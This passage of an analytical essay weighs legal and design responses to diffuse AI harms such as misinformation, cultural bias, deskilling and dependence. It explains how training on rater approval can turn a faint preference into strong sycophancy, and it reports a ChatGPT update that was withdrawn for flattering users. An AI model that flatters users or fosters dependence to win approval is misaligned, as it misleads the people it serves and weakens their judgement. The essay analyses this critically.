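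Often only an expert would spot such faults. Each one misinforms a reader slightly, and over time they may degrade a whole society's knowledge, especially if developers train new models on text that older ones produced. Wachter and colleagues compare this with environmental harm, because no individual feels much of it at once.

They find few duties to tell the truth in EU law, and most of those bind particular professions, sectors or public bodies. The most promising precedent they identify is a German case from 2013. When people typed a businessman's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "fraud" and "Scientology". The suggestions merely reflected other people's searches, but the Federal Court of Justice held Google responsible because users expect suggestions to have some connection with the facts. Users surely expect at least as much of a chatbot. But the court required Google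 to act only after a complaint, and the interest it protected was reputation, which a wrong answer about a maternity ward does not damage.

The proposed duty would fill this gap by requiring developers to draw on a variety of sources, not just on whatever their training data repeated most often. They would also have to report to public institutions and civil society on how they did this, and consult the people concerned on contentious topics.

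A government able to punish false answers could also punish inconvenient ones. Wachter and colleagues reply that no single body, public or private, should be the sole arbiter of truth. The duty they propose concerns how a developer finds, supports and qualifies factual claims, and does not require models to match an official body of knowledge. They also point out that developers already control most of what chatbots present as acceptable, and do so in private.

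The reply is convincing for some faults on the list. An inspector can check whether a cited article exists and supports the claim without having an opinion on the subject. It is less convincing for one-sided sources, because the inspector has to decide which viewpoints an answer should include. Most people would want several in an answer about pensions and fewer in one about whether vaccines cause autism, and a regulator who draws that line is making a judgement about truth. Wachter and colleagues concede in a note that observers can reasonably disagree about whether a particular answer is careless, and a company facing a fine would certainly quote that concession.

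The duty would probably cover a chatbot that confidently repeated the town's mistake about the maternity ward. It would be less likely to cover the slanted pensions assistant, since its figures are right and it gives both sides. It would protect the letting agent when she asked for facts, but most of her questions are about what she should do.

Part of this may be possible without a new duty. In 2024, Wachter and colleagues thought the Digital Services Act was unlikely to apply to companies that develop chatbots. The Commission has since designated ChatGPT under the Act, so it could ask OpenAI for better sourcing to reduce risks to civic discourse.

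### Epistemic subordination

An answer can be accurate and well sourced and still reflect only one culture's way of seeing a question. Abiri and Towfigh (2026) argue in *Epistemic Subordination* that generative AI makes the majority's way of knowing the default and treats every other way as a deviation. The internet text used for training is mostly English and Western. Training compresses it into billions of numbers that nobody can trace back to their sources. Later adjustments, they say, change the model's output but not its underlying knowledge. Their example is Google's Gemini, which had instructions to produce diverse images and generated racially diverse Nazi soldiers.

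Equality law usually involves identifying a particular practice that disadvantages a group, such as a diploma requirement, and comparing its results with those of a neutral process. Abiri and Towfigh argue that a generative model has no single criterion to strike down, and that the model has become the baseline for comparison.

This goes too far for ordinary employment decisions. The main US employment discrimination statute lets a court treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if nobody can separate its parts. A rejected applicant might therefore have a case against an employer that relied on a biased model.

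The argument is stronger where nobody has been rejected. A religious school that uses AI to prepare lessons may bring secular, Western assumptions into them. The school has always been able to choose its own textbooks, but it cannot spend hundreds of millions of dollars training its own model. It has treated no pupil worse than any other, so there is no unequal treatment for equality law to address. Laws on cultural and religious rights protect the school from outside pressure, but here the school itself introduced the influence.

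Some of the evidence is about unequal accuracy across languages, which is a simpler problem. Abiri and Towfigh cite a 2025 benchmark on which the best models answered 80.7% of questions correctly in English and 57.0% in Yoruba. This gap seriously disadvantages Yoruba speakers, but better training data might close it without making the model's assumptions any less Western.

Abiri and Towfigh want the law to regulate training itself, including the choice of data and alignment methods. They mention experimental techniques such as a general model that draws on smaller ones, each trained on the knowledge of one community. Another technique trains a model to reflect the full range of people's values instead of the majority's. These examples are hard to reconcile with their claim that training makes the default irreversible, because some of the techniques add to or adjust an existing model. If the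 techniques succeed, the harm is easier to repair than Abiri and Towfigh suggest. They leave a full legal proposal for later, so it is not yet clear who could enforce the interest or how a court would determine whether a model was diverse enough.

### Looking for units and baselines

Environmental law often works by setting limits. From 2030, EU law will limit fine particles in the air to an annual average of 10 micrograms per cubic metre, down from 25. Inspectors can measure the concentration, and nobody disputes that less of this pollution is better.

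Shared knowledge has no such unit, but an agency could test how often popular assistants answer local questions correctly, or count the independent sources that support their answers. It could also record how long a correction takes to reach people who believed the mistake, or measure how far political opponents agree on basic facts. These measures can conflict. If everyone in the town asked the same assistant about the maternity ward, agreement would go up even if the assistant was wrong.

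Choosing a baseline is harder. If the agency used autumn 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, it would treat the age of social media as a healthy state of public knowledge. A date before social media would do the same for a time when a few newspapers and broadcasters decided what most people heard.

Skill is easier to measure. An examiner can ask a lawyer to draft a contract without AI, much as airline pilots must show in a simulator that they can handle system failures. But losing a skill does not always harm society, and few people regret that engineers can no longer use a slide rule. Somebody would have to decide which skills matter enough to protect. There is a strong case for protecting a surgeon's ability to carry on when the software fails, and a weaker one for protecting a lawyer's ability to draft contracts without AI.

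Smuha suggests breaking abstract interests into more concrete parts, as the World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index does to compare countries on the components of the rule of law. An index like this is useful for spotting a decline, but it is less clear that a court could fine a company because a score had fallen.

Environmental law offers her some better support, because parts of it manage without a simple unit. Under EU water law, authorities grade a river partly by comparing its fish, plants and invertebrates with those expected in a nearly undisturbed river of the same type. The grades involve a good deal of expert judgement but still have legal force. In a 2015 case about deepening the river Weser, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that authorities must normally refuse a project that would lower a river's grade on even one of these elements. Regulators could in principle grade a country's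 shared knowledge in a similar way. But ecologists can still use fairly clean rivers as a standard, and regulators would have no equivalent, because nobody can point to a society whose knowledge has been left undisturbed.

The analogy therefore supports Smuha's procedural rights much better than it supports limits. A council can publish an assessment of its planning model, and a resident can sue if it doesn't, even if no one has decided how much reliance on rankings is too much. But these rights don't guarantee a good result. Authorities have approved many motorways after reading long assessments of the damage, and a council could listen to every objection and still install the model.

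## Fifth view: much of this should stay outside the law

The older bakery gets no compensation for its lost customers, and few people think it should, because a law protecting it would keep better bakeries from opening. Supporters of the fifth view think many of AI's diffuse harms are like the bakery's loss. They would deliberately leave the letting agent without a claim, and they distrust proposals for new rights to sound judgement or reliable knowledge.

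People who hold this view base their arguments on free speech, personal autonomy, the history of earlier technologies and the role of elected governments. Few of them make all four arguments, and two of the four conflict.

### Free speech and the Garcia case

The leading American case on chatbots and free speech arose from the death of Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida. He had spent months in intimate conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played a queen from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024, just after telling it that he could come home to it and receiving an encouraging reply. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the service, and Google, where the technology began.

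The company's main defence was that the First Amendment, which stops American governments from restricting free speech, protects what its chatbots write. The amendment also limits private lawsuits, because a court that awards damages over speech is using the state's power to penalise that speech. The case concerned a death, which is not a diffuse harm, but the defence would apply equally to slower harms.

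Judge Anne Conway ruled on this in May 2025. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller assert the rights of young men who were not allowed to buy beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech at all. She drew on a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised in 2024 about whether any human has chosen to express something when a platform tells an AI to remove whatever is "hateful" and leaves the rest to the machine. Conway also let the product liability claims go ahead where they concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks, and not the ideas in the conversations.

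Free-speech lawyers were dismayed. Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), wrote that stringing words together is literally the definition of speech. The fullest argument for protection is in *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group that wanted Conway to allow an immediate appeal. FIRE relies on the rights of developers and users, not on any rights of the chatbot. It argues that developers express themselves when they choose training material and fine-tune a model, much as parade organisers do when they choose who marches, and that users add their own expression through their prompts. It also points out that people have sued over libels by chatbots, and only speech can be libel.

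FIRE worries mainly about what a government could do if AI output had no protection. The government could forbid chatbots to criticise officials, or make them omit the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War, from answers about military history.

The argument from developers' rights is least convincing for alignment-relevant harms. Flattery that a model picked up from users' ratings is hard to describe as its developer's message. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, concede that developers' rights may be difficult to extend to words that nobody could predict. They think courts may not need to decide this, because users have their own rights to listen and speak. Volokh and another law professor, Jane Bambauer, took the same approach in a brief in Garcia. According to the legal commentary site CAFE, they argued that AI is a new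 tool for thinking and communicating, and that people have a right to use it to receive and create information.

*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) gives this some support. The Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office for foreign communist propaganda before it would deliver any. The readers had constitutional rights even though the foreign governments that sent the propaganda may have had none. Dobson Santiago, in *The Listener's First Amendment* (2026), infers that a reader can have a right to a chatbot's words though the chatbot has no rights to them itself.

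Critics reply that a listener needs speech to listen to. Salib (2024) argues that AI outputs are nobody's protected speech, because no person is communicating through them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) compares output to the crash of a falling tree, which does not become speech when somebody hears it. Unlike the crash, however, AI output can give a reader information, such as whether the maternity ward is closing. Dobson Santiago would ask whether the output means something to its reader, which seems a better test than what went on inside the machine.

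CAFE instead argues that free speech presupposes a mind that can evaluate what it hears, so a teenager who can no longer tell a chatbot from a person may have lost the ability that makes the right to listen worth having. This argument applies less clearly to the letting agent, who knows she is talking to a machine. CAFE also concedes that letting officials decide which conversations deserve protection would give them an unprecedented tool of censorship. It proposes starting with duties to gather evidence, such as requiring companies to study the psychological effects of companion chatbots before offering them to minors.

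Garcia settled in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed Conway's ruling. The same week as that ruling, a Georgia judge applied ordinary libel law to ChatGPT's false claim that a radio host was an embezzler. OpenAI won, but the judge treated the output much like a publisher's speech. The free speech argument has since come up again in a federal suit over the shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiff, whose husband died in the attack, has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

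Even if courts fully recognized a model's output as speech, developers would not be immune from liability. Libel and misleading advertising would still be unlawful, so much of what the American states allege against OpenAI would survive. Courts could also follow Conway in separating an app's design from its content. Goldman calls that distinction "completely nonsensical", and for sycophancy he has a point. A tendency to agree is part of a model's design, but it consists entirely of content the model produces. Dobson Santiago, who defends the distinction, admits that a rule against a manipulative design comes close to a rule against the speech itself.

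The free-speech argument therefore rebuts many proposals on epistemic degradation and gradual manipulation, at least in the United States. A wrong answer about a hospital libels nobody, and a government that punished it would be policing ordinary factual mistakes. European courts also protect the right to receive information but allow more restrictions on it. The argument has little bearing on deskilling, because a trainee who never learns to draft contracts is worse off whatever wording the software produces. It does not rebut proposals on aggregate disempowerment either, because refusing someone a flat or a loan is a decision, which American law already regulates without treating it as a protected opinion.

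### The cost of vague liability

FIRE also objects that lawsuits would harm useful products. American courts have long refused to make publishers and broadcasters pay for the effect of their ideas on an audience. In 1979, for example, a Florida court rejected a claim that television networks had made a boy addicted to violent programmes, which he then imitated. Judges feared that liability would lead networks to broadcast only what could not upset the most sensitive viewer. FIRE expects AI developers to react to lawsuits in the same way.

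Suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot whether to leave their jobs. Most find the conversation useful, but fifty come to rely on the chatbot for every decision, as the letting agent does. The developer earns a few pence from each conversation. If it might owe thousands of pounds to each of the fifty, and no court has said what kind of advice weakens a person's judgement, its safest course is to refuse to answer anyone. That refusal would also cause a diffuse harm, because the other 99,950 people would lose something useful and none of them could sue over advice they never received.

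Bambauer adds, in *Negligent AI Speech*, that people have always given each other a great deal of bad advice, and the law has had to decide how much of it to tolerate. A chatbot that gives poor advice about a quarrel may still give better advice than the friend somebody would otherwise have asked.

Liability could also change who can build AI products. Conway allowed a claim that Google was responsible as the maker of a component of Character.AI. Goldman thinks her reasoning suggests that anyone who supplies a model for other companies' products might be liable for whatever those products do. Developers might then keep their models to themselves, leaving the market to a few large firms. Someone worried about aggregate disempowerment would consider that a bad result.

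These costs are real, but some of the predictions look exaggerated. Goldman mentioned the possibility that plaintiffs' lawyers would "extinguish the AI industry", but the industry has survived many lawsuits since. Doctors and carmakers have also worked for decades under a duty as loose as "reasonable care". However, the injuries they can be liable for, such as a broken leg, are more clearly defined than a damaged capacity to decide. The argument is therefore strong against damages for weakened judgement in general. It is much weaker against a specific duty, such as testing a model for sycophancy before release, because a company can find out in advance whether it has complied.

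### Adults who choose to rely on machines

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to other people. He accepted that people can choose badly. He compared judgement to a muscle that needs exercise, and he had a low opinion of anyone who let others plan their life. But he thought the law should leave such people alone and their neighbours should offer advice and criticism instead. Mill would probably have regarded the letting agent's dependence as a serious loss and still refused her a legal remedy.

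In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, applies a similar idea to chatbots. He thinks attempts to restrict what AI can say are really attacks on its users, because they assume that people cannot weigh ideas for themselves. He cites a 1943 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a town's ban on ringing doorbells to hand out leaflets. The Court reasoned that each householder, rather than the town, should decide whether to listen.

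Relying on someone else's judgement can itself be an autonomous choice. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them. A person who enters a monastery or joins the army because they want its discipline does not become less autonomous for that reason alone. The same could be true of a law firm partner who would rather spend her time with clients than keep up her drafting.

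People can also be influenced without losing their agency, since everyone gets most of their opinions from other people. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than many suppose. They compare what they hear with what they already believe and consider whether the source is reliable, and most attempts at mass persuasion fail. On this account, the man who fell out with his sister may simply have found the assistant's reasons convincing. Nobody would suggest suing a loyal friend who took his side every evening, as the assistant did.

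Dworkin's theory contains the best reply. He also requires that the influences on a person's reflection not subvert it, and he gives manipulation and hypnosis as examples of influences that do. A friend who knows the sister will sometimes disagree with the man. An assistant that has learned to agree gives him reasons for his side, but it would have argued for his sister's side if she had been typing, and he can't see this from his conversation. He can weigh its arguments well and still be badly misled about how much its agreement supports his view.

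Feinberg thought the law could respond to such cases without overruling anyone's voluntary choice. In *Harm to Self* (1986) he defended "soft" paternalism, under which the state may step in to prevent a choice that is not really voluntary, or to find out whether a choice is voluntary. This would justify telling users that a chatbot tends to agree with them, and perhaps stronger measures for anyone who can no longer stop using it, but not taking it away from an adult who understood all this and still wanted it.

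Autonomy is a good answer to deskilling when people chose to give up the skill, and to many complaints about the gradual manipulation of adults who knew what they were using. But the trainee did not choose the software that drafts the firm's contracts, and the people who apply for flats did not choose to be ranked. The townspeople who no longer agree about the hospital are affected by their neighbours' choices as well as their own. Even if everyone had chosen, that would not settle whether a population can give up control step by step without being harmed.

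### Writing, calculators and false alarms

People have long feared losing mental skills. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warns that writing will make people forgetful, because they will rely on marks instead of their memories. The king was partly right, since few people today can recite an epic poem, but hardly anyone would give up writing to regain that ability.

Later tools have had mixed effects. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies of calculators in schools and found that pupils who used them alongside ordinary teaching generally became better at arithmetic on paper. The exception was the American fourth grade (about age nine), where regular use seemed to do harm. Satellite navigation has a worse record. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested fifty drivers and found that those who had used it most had poorer spatial memory. They retested thirteen of the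 drivers three years later, and the heavier users had declined more. The sample is small, but even if the finding is right, few people want to restrict satnavs.

Barthold expects today's anxiety about AI to look overblown in time, like earlier panics over new media. The psychologist Amy Orben's *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) describes one from 1941, when a researcher judged that more than half the children she studied were severely addicted to crime stories on the radio and in films. But Orben does not conclude that such worries are always wrong. She argues that researchers start from scratch with each new technology and produce useful evidence too late to guide policy, so a panic may have been forgotten only because people moved on before anyone had an answer.

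Alarms about misinformation have a similar history. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute then counted only 27 viral pieces of AI-made content across that year's British, French and European Parliament elections, and found no sign that they had changed a result. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Mercier had argued in 2023 that the fears were exaggerated because demand limits misinformation more than supply does. Most people see little of it and a small minority seek it out, they argued, so making it easier to produce would not greatly increase how much people consume.

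This is good evidence against the fear that fake articles and videos would overwhelm elections, but much weaker evidence about chatbots that people consult for facts. The woman who asked about the maternity ward wanted the truth from a source she trusted, so a lack of demand for falsehoods does not protect her from a wrong answer. Barthold cites a finding that 60% of Americans use AI to find information. He offers it as a reason to keep the government away from chatbots, but it also means that chatbots' mistakes reach many people who would never visit a fake news site.

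The comparison with past technologies also depends on the examples chosen. Adding lead to petrol was once an ordinary improvement that made engines run better. Some scientists warned in the 1920s that it was dangerous, but the United States only began to phase it out in the 1970s. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that childhood exposure to lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. Hardly anyone could have noticed such a small loss in themselves or proved who had caused it.

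History therefore gives good reasons for calm about many lost skills and about crude fakes. It offers less reassurance about gradual manipulation, because calculators did not adapt their answers to please their users. It offers almost none about aggregate disempowerment, because earlier tools mostly helped people carry out decisions rather than making the decisions for them.

### Losses for politicians to deal with

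Regulation got the lead out of petrol, and some people think a society should use it to deal with any loss that everybody shares. The Oklahoma judges who overturned the opioid award similarly considered their state's drug crisis a matter for legislators.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller explained why courts struggle with such problems in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978). He compared some disputes to a spider's web, in which pulling one strand changes the tension in all the others. A judge hears from the two sides about one strand. If the trainee sued the maker of the drafting software, the judge would learn much more about her and the company than about clients who can now afford a lawyer or the training other firms provide. A legislature can hear from all of them, and it can also spend money, which a court deciding her claim generally cannot do.

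Schools and professions already deal with some lost skills in this way, without anyone having to sue. England's main mathematics exam for sixteen-year-olds includes a paper without calculators. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, then brought the subject back in 2015 because an enemy can jam or hack satellite navigation. The academy could bring it back only because some people still knew how to teach it.

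Elections also seem the natural remedy when a council lets a model rank planning objections, because residents can vote for councillors who promise to drop it. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, argue that such systems should need authorisation from the people subject to them, given through representative institutions. They would let local bodies such as tenants' councils accept or reject algorithmic tools within their own domains, which would suit the housing association well. But they would not leave everything to politics, as they also propose a constitutional right for individuals to resist systems that intrude on conscience, even before any harm has occurred.

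The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known reason to doubt that legislatures will act. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise much more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. A developer that stands to lose millions from a new rule will hire lobbyists, while a million users whose judgement has slightly weakened will not organise at all. Because each person's loss is small, diffuse harms are easy for politicians to ignore as well as hard to bring to court. Lead, for example, stayed in petrol for about fifty years after the first warnings.

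Aggregate disempowerment poses a further difficulty, because the remedy depends on the influence that people are losing. Voters can still remove a planning model while councillors understand it and someone remembers how to do the work by hand, but after ten years the council may have no one left who remembers.

With those reservations, politics is a good way to address deskilling and the early stages of aggregate disempowerment. It can also reduce epistemic degradation somewhat, for example by paying for local news. It can do little for the man who fell out with his sister, because schools and public spending have little influence on what an assistant tells him at home.

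In the United States, the political argument also conflicts with the argument from free speech. A state legislature that required chatbots to give balanced answers about pensions would be doing what FIRE and Barthold fear. Inyoung Cheong, whose talk on the subject appears in Princeton CITP's *Balancing Free Speech & Safety* (2025), thinks companies could plausibly use the First Amendment to challenge EU-style rules against manipulation. Public spending would meet far fewer objections, because a state can pay a reporter to attend the hospital board's meetings without telling any chatbot what to say.

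## Sixth view: developers should prevent these harms in training and design

Free-speech groups like FIRE would oppose a state that ordered chatbots to give balanced answers about pensions, but they would defend a developer that chose to train its model that way. Supporters of the sixth view want developers to use this freedom. A law against a harm needs a definition that will hold up in court, while a developer only needs a description of good behaviour clear enough to train on and test. For example, a developer can use "Don't take the user's side just to please him" as an instruction for a model, even though it would not work as a statute.

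The developer can also notice a problem that no single user sees. It can describe the man's quarrel with his sister to the assistant twice, once from each side, and check whether the assistant agrees with both of them.

### How training on approval produces flattery

A language model first learns to predict text. To turn it into an assistant, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people choose which of two answers to the same question they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns from these choices to score any answer by how much people would like it. Developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

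Suppose the people comparing answers are nearly impartial, and when two answers about a family quarrel are otherwise equally good, they choose the one that takes the user's side 55% of the time. Developers usually train the reward model so that the chance of people preferring one answer to another is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the first answer's score minus the second's. A 55% preference gives a gap of about 0.2.

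The next step magnifies this. In theory, fully optimising the assistant multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4. An assistant that took the user's side half the time would now do so 88% of the time, or 98% if the penalty were half as strong. Real training is messier, but the example shows how a faint preference among raters can become a strong habit in a model, even though nobody involved wanted an assistant that nearly always agrees.

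Something similar happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when it withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the update flattered users heavily. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it before its release seemed to like it.

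Dependence can develop in much the same way because users rate replies long before the harm appears. The letting agent might have given a thumbs-up to a clear verdict on which tenant to believe. Two years later she can't make up her mind, but no particular reply caused this, so she has nothing to mark down. The training data therefore includes her approval but not the later harm. The trainee lawyer, with a deadline that afternoon, would probably rate a finished contract above a question about what she thinks it should contain. If the company also chooses between versions of the chatbot by how many users come back the following week, it will tend to choose the one that people depend on.

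### What developers have written down

Developers can counteract this by also training the model towards a written description of how it should behave. The most detailed one is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January and uses to train its general-access Claude models.

Anthropic wants Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to encourage excessive reliance on itself, but it accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve. This standard is close to Gerald Dworkin's idea of autonomy. It would let the law firm partner have her contracts drafted and would give the trainee some teaching if she asked. But if the firm sets up the system and tells it to produce finished drafts, Claude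 should generally follow that instruction because the firm has an ordinary business reason for it, and the trainee may never get the chance to say what she wants.

Askell and colleagues also deal with effects too small to matter in one conversation. Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, so they want it to offer balanced perspectives and encourage independent thinking. They also suggest that it imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose its response as a policy for all of them. This would be a good way to think about the slanted pensions assistant, but a court hearing one user's complaint would find it hard to apply.

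Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Such schemes have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse, but AI could make those people unnecessary. Anthropic recognises that existing laws may fail to prevent harmful concentrations of power, and it wants Claude to take that danger into account whether or not the law requires it.

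But Anthropic judges legitimacy mainly by whether someone gains or uses power fairly, openly and subject to checks such as courts and elections. The housing association, the bank and the council in the earlier example all meet that standard. A model that followed the constitution perfectly would probably help them set up their rankings, and the town would still lose control of its decisions.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI explains that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue independently. Otherwise, it argues, it would have to decide what is good for society and train its models to refuse everything else. For example, a model asked to help with a business plan for a tobacco company should help without first asking the user to justify the business ethically. This approach respects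 users' freedom, but it leaves little room for a model to consider harms to society beyond the fixed limits that OpenAI sets.

Some of those limits do concern society. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* included "red-line principles" that ruled out using its models to manipulate people on a large scale or to erode participation in civic life. OpenAI also sets a default against sycophancy and commits to optimising responses for users' benefit and not for "revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site".

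OpenAI has revised the document twice since the summer. The August version clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). This could help if someone repeats the mistake about the maternity ward in a question. According to the release note in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI reorganised the guidance on 29 October around five values: human agency, faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, and care.

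Neither company claims that its models always behave as described. OpenAI concedes that training can accidentally teach a model to act against the Model Spec, and has released tests to measure how often this happens. Outsiders know even less about how the documents affect the models. The legal scholar Yuval Shany complains in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that Anthropic reveals little about how it builds the constitution into training. He also thinks the company avoids the question of what happens if Claude's loyalty to Anthropic conflicts with its commitment to an environment where people can trust what they learn.

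### The "Brainrot" survey

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), two computer scientists at the University of Copenhagen, tried to measure how much attention developers and AI researchers pay to deskilling and addiction. They first collected technical reports and similar documents from 2022 to 2025 on seven model families, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. They searched these for keywords such as "deskill", "offload" and "addictive", then read the matches to check that they were relevant. Developers had considered discrimination and hate speech from the start and had recently given more attention to cyberattacks and weapons, but they had paid far less attention to deskilling and addiction.

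The second search covered the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading AI conferences. About 18,000 papers appeared in 2025, and more than 2,000 of them concerned AI safety. Only 10 dealt with cognitive and mental health. Across all four years, Chalkidis and Søgaard found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

These numbers are approximate, as Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge, because there were too many papers to check by hand. The search also missed some relevant work. The published keyword list has no term for sycophancy, which many AI researchers study. Much of the research on lost skills, including some of the studies they cite, appears in medical journals or at conferences on how people use computers. Their list of company documents includes neither Anthropic's constitutions nor the Model Spec. The survey is therefore good evidence that technical AI researchers neglect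 deskilling, but weaker evidence that developers have given no thought to dependence.

Chalkidis and Søgaard offer five explanations, which they describe as largely their own perception:

- Developers concentrate on risks that regulations cover, because breaking the law is expensive.
- They also concentrate on whatever makes people trust a product and feel comfortable using it.
- A violent or hateful reply is easy to identify, whereas a fading skill shows up only over many conversations, if at all.
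- Researchers prefer problems on which they can expect quick progress.
- Universities follow the industry's priorities, because companies have most of the money, computing power and talent.

The first explanation is a problem for the sixth view. If developers mostly train models to avoid harms that the law already recognises, that training will have the same gaps as the list of protected interests.

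Chalkidis and Søgaard's main technical remedy is "critical AI feedback", which means training or instructing an assistant to involve the user in the work. They tried this by adding a short instruction to DeepSeek V3.2. When asked for a recipe, the model normally gave a long answer straight away. With the instruction, it asked questions that required the user to think about what they wanted. They present three such examples as toy demonstrations and did not test whether anyone's thinking improved.

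An assistant like this might help the letting agent by making her work out her own opinion of the bypass. It would also irritate people who just want a recipe. Askell and colleagues warn against unnecessary clarifying questions and condescension. Their test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection, and somebody who has happily given up cooking from memory would. A developer could offer critical feedback as a setting, but the people who most need it may be the least likely to turn it on.

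Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that an assistant could recommend a break to people who have become dependent on it or, if that fails, stop responding after a set time. They point out that companies already cut off free users who reach a limit, though for financial reasons. They doubt that companies will adopt such measures voluntarily, so they also want public information campaigns and regulation. China has announced rules on human-like AI services that include limits on usage time and reminders that the user is talking to a machine.

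### Training models to respect the law

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote its own rules, which worries people who think a private company should not decide how a billion people's assistants behave. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, propose drawing on law instead, by designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. This approach, called legal alignment, differs from regulation, which places duties on the companies that make or use the systems.

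They describe three ways of doing this. A model can follow the rules that would bind a human in its position. For example, an AI agent writing an advertisement would not commit fraud, even though the law does not treat it as a person. A model can also use lawyers' methods of interpretation to apply vague instructions to new situations. Finally, developers can borrow legal structures, such as the duty of loyalty that a trustee owes to a beneficiary.

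The attraction of legal rules is their legitimacy. Unlike company constitutions, legal rules in a democracy come from a public process that people can observe and influence, and they have centuries of court decisions working out what they mean in particular disputes.

But a model that obeyed every law could still cause all four harms. It could agree with the man about his sister, draft every contract for the trainee and put the case for a later retirement age first, because all of this is generally legal. Kolt and colleagues accept that legal alignment is only a "lower bound". They argue that it can reduce gradual and diffuse harms, but their main examples are discriminatory decisions, nonconsensual sexual images and online scams, which all involve unlawful activity.

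The duty of loyalty is more promising. A financial adviser who owes this duty must put the client's interests first, and can't excuse bad advice by saying that the client enjoyed hearing it. A chatbot trained to the same standard would have to consider whether constant agreement was good for the letting agent, even if she had suffered no injury that a court would recognise. But the duty protects only the user. An assistant could be completely loyal to the bank that uses it to rank borrowers without protecting the borrowers or the town.

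### Promises and profits

An obvious objection to the sixth view is that companies will abandon these rules when they become expensive. A chatbot that tells people to take a break loses traffic, and a rival can leave that advice out. Chalkidis and Søgaard see no clear economic incentive for developers to act. In *The Code Is Not the Law*, Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) add that calling a document like Claude's a constitution may obscure who has the power to shape an AI's behaviour and who is accountable for it. A real constitution limits the people who govern under it, whereas Anthropic can rewrite Claude's whenever it likes.

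*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* makes a similar criticism using Anthropic's work for the US Department of Defense. Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, but it does not govern the version of Claude that the military uses. The article also reports that in February 2026 the department demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions, one of which concerned fully autonomous weapons. A company can therefore keep to its principles under commercial pressure, but the public has to rely on the company choosing to do so.

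Supporters reply that a published promise can acquire legal force. An authority can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead consumers, as the American suits against OpenAI show. If a state obtained internal records showing that OpenAI had deliberately trained ChatGPT to keep people talking without benefit to them, the state could use those records and the company's commitment on time-on-site to allege deception. It would not have to prove that anyone had become dependent, or that independence of mind is a protected interest.

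This works best against a company that knowingly does the opposite of what it promised. It works much less well against accidental sycophancy, because OpenAI's commitment concerns what it intends to optimise, and the company admits that training can go wrong. A court might also find a phrase such as "user benefit" too vague to mislead anybody. If promises led to lawsuits, the developers that publish the most about their models would face the greatest legal risk, and cautious companies would make fewer promises.

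Legislators could reduce that last problem by requiring every large developer to publish its rules. California's 2025 law on frontier AI already requires large developers to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and prohibits materially false statements about whether they are following it. A similar law on sycophancy and dependence would not need to define either, because each developer would have to write its own definitions and keep to them, although some would no doubt write undemanding ones.

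## What has been measured about beliefs and shared knowledge

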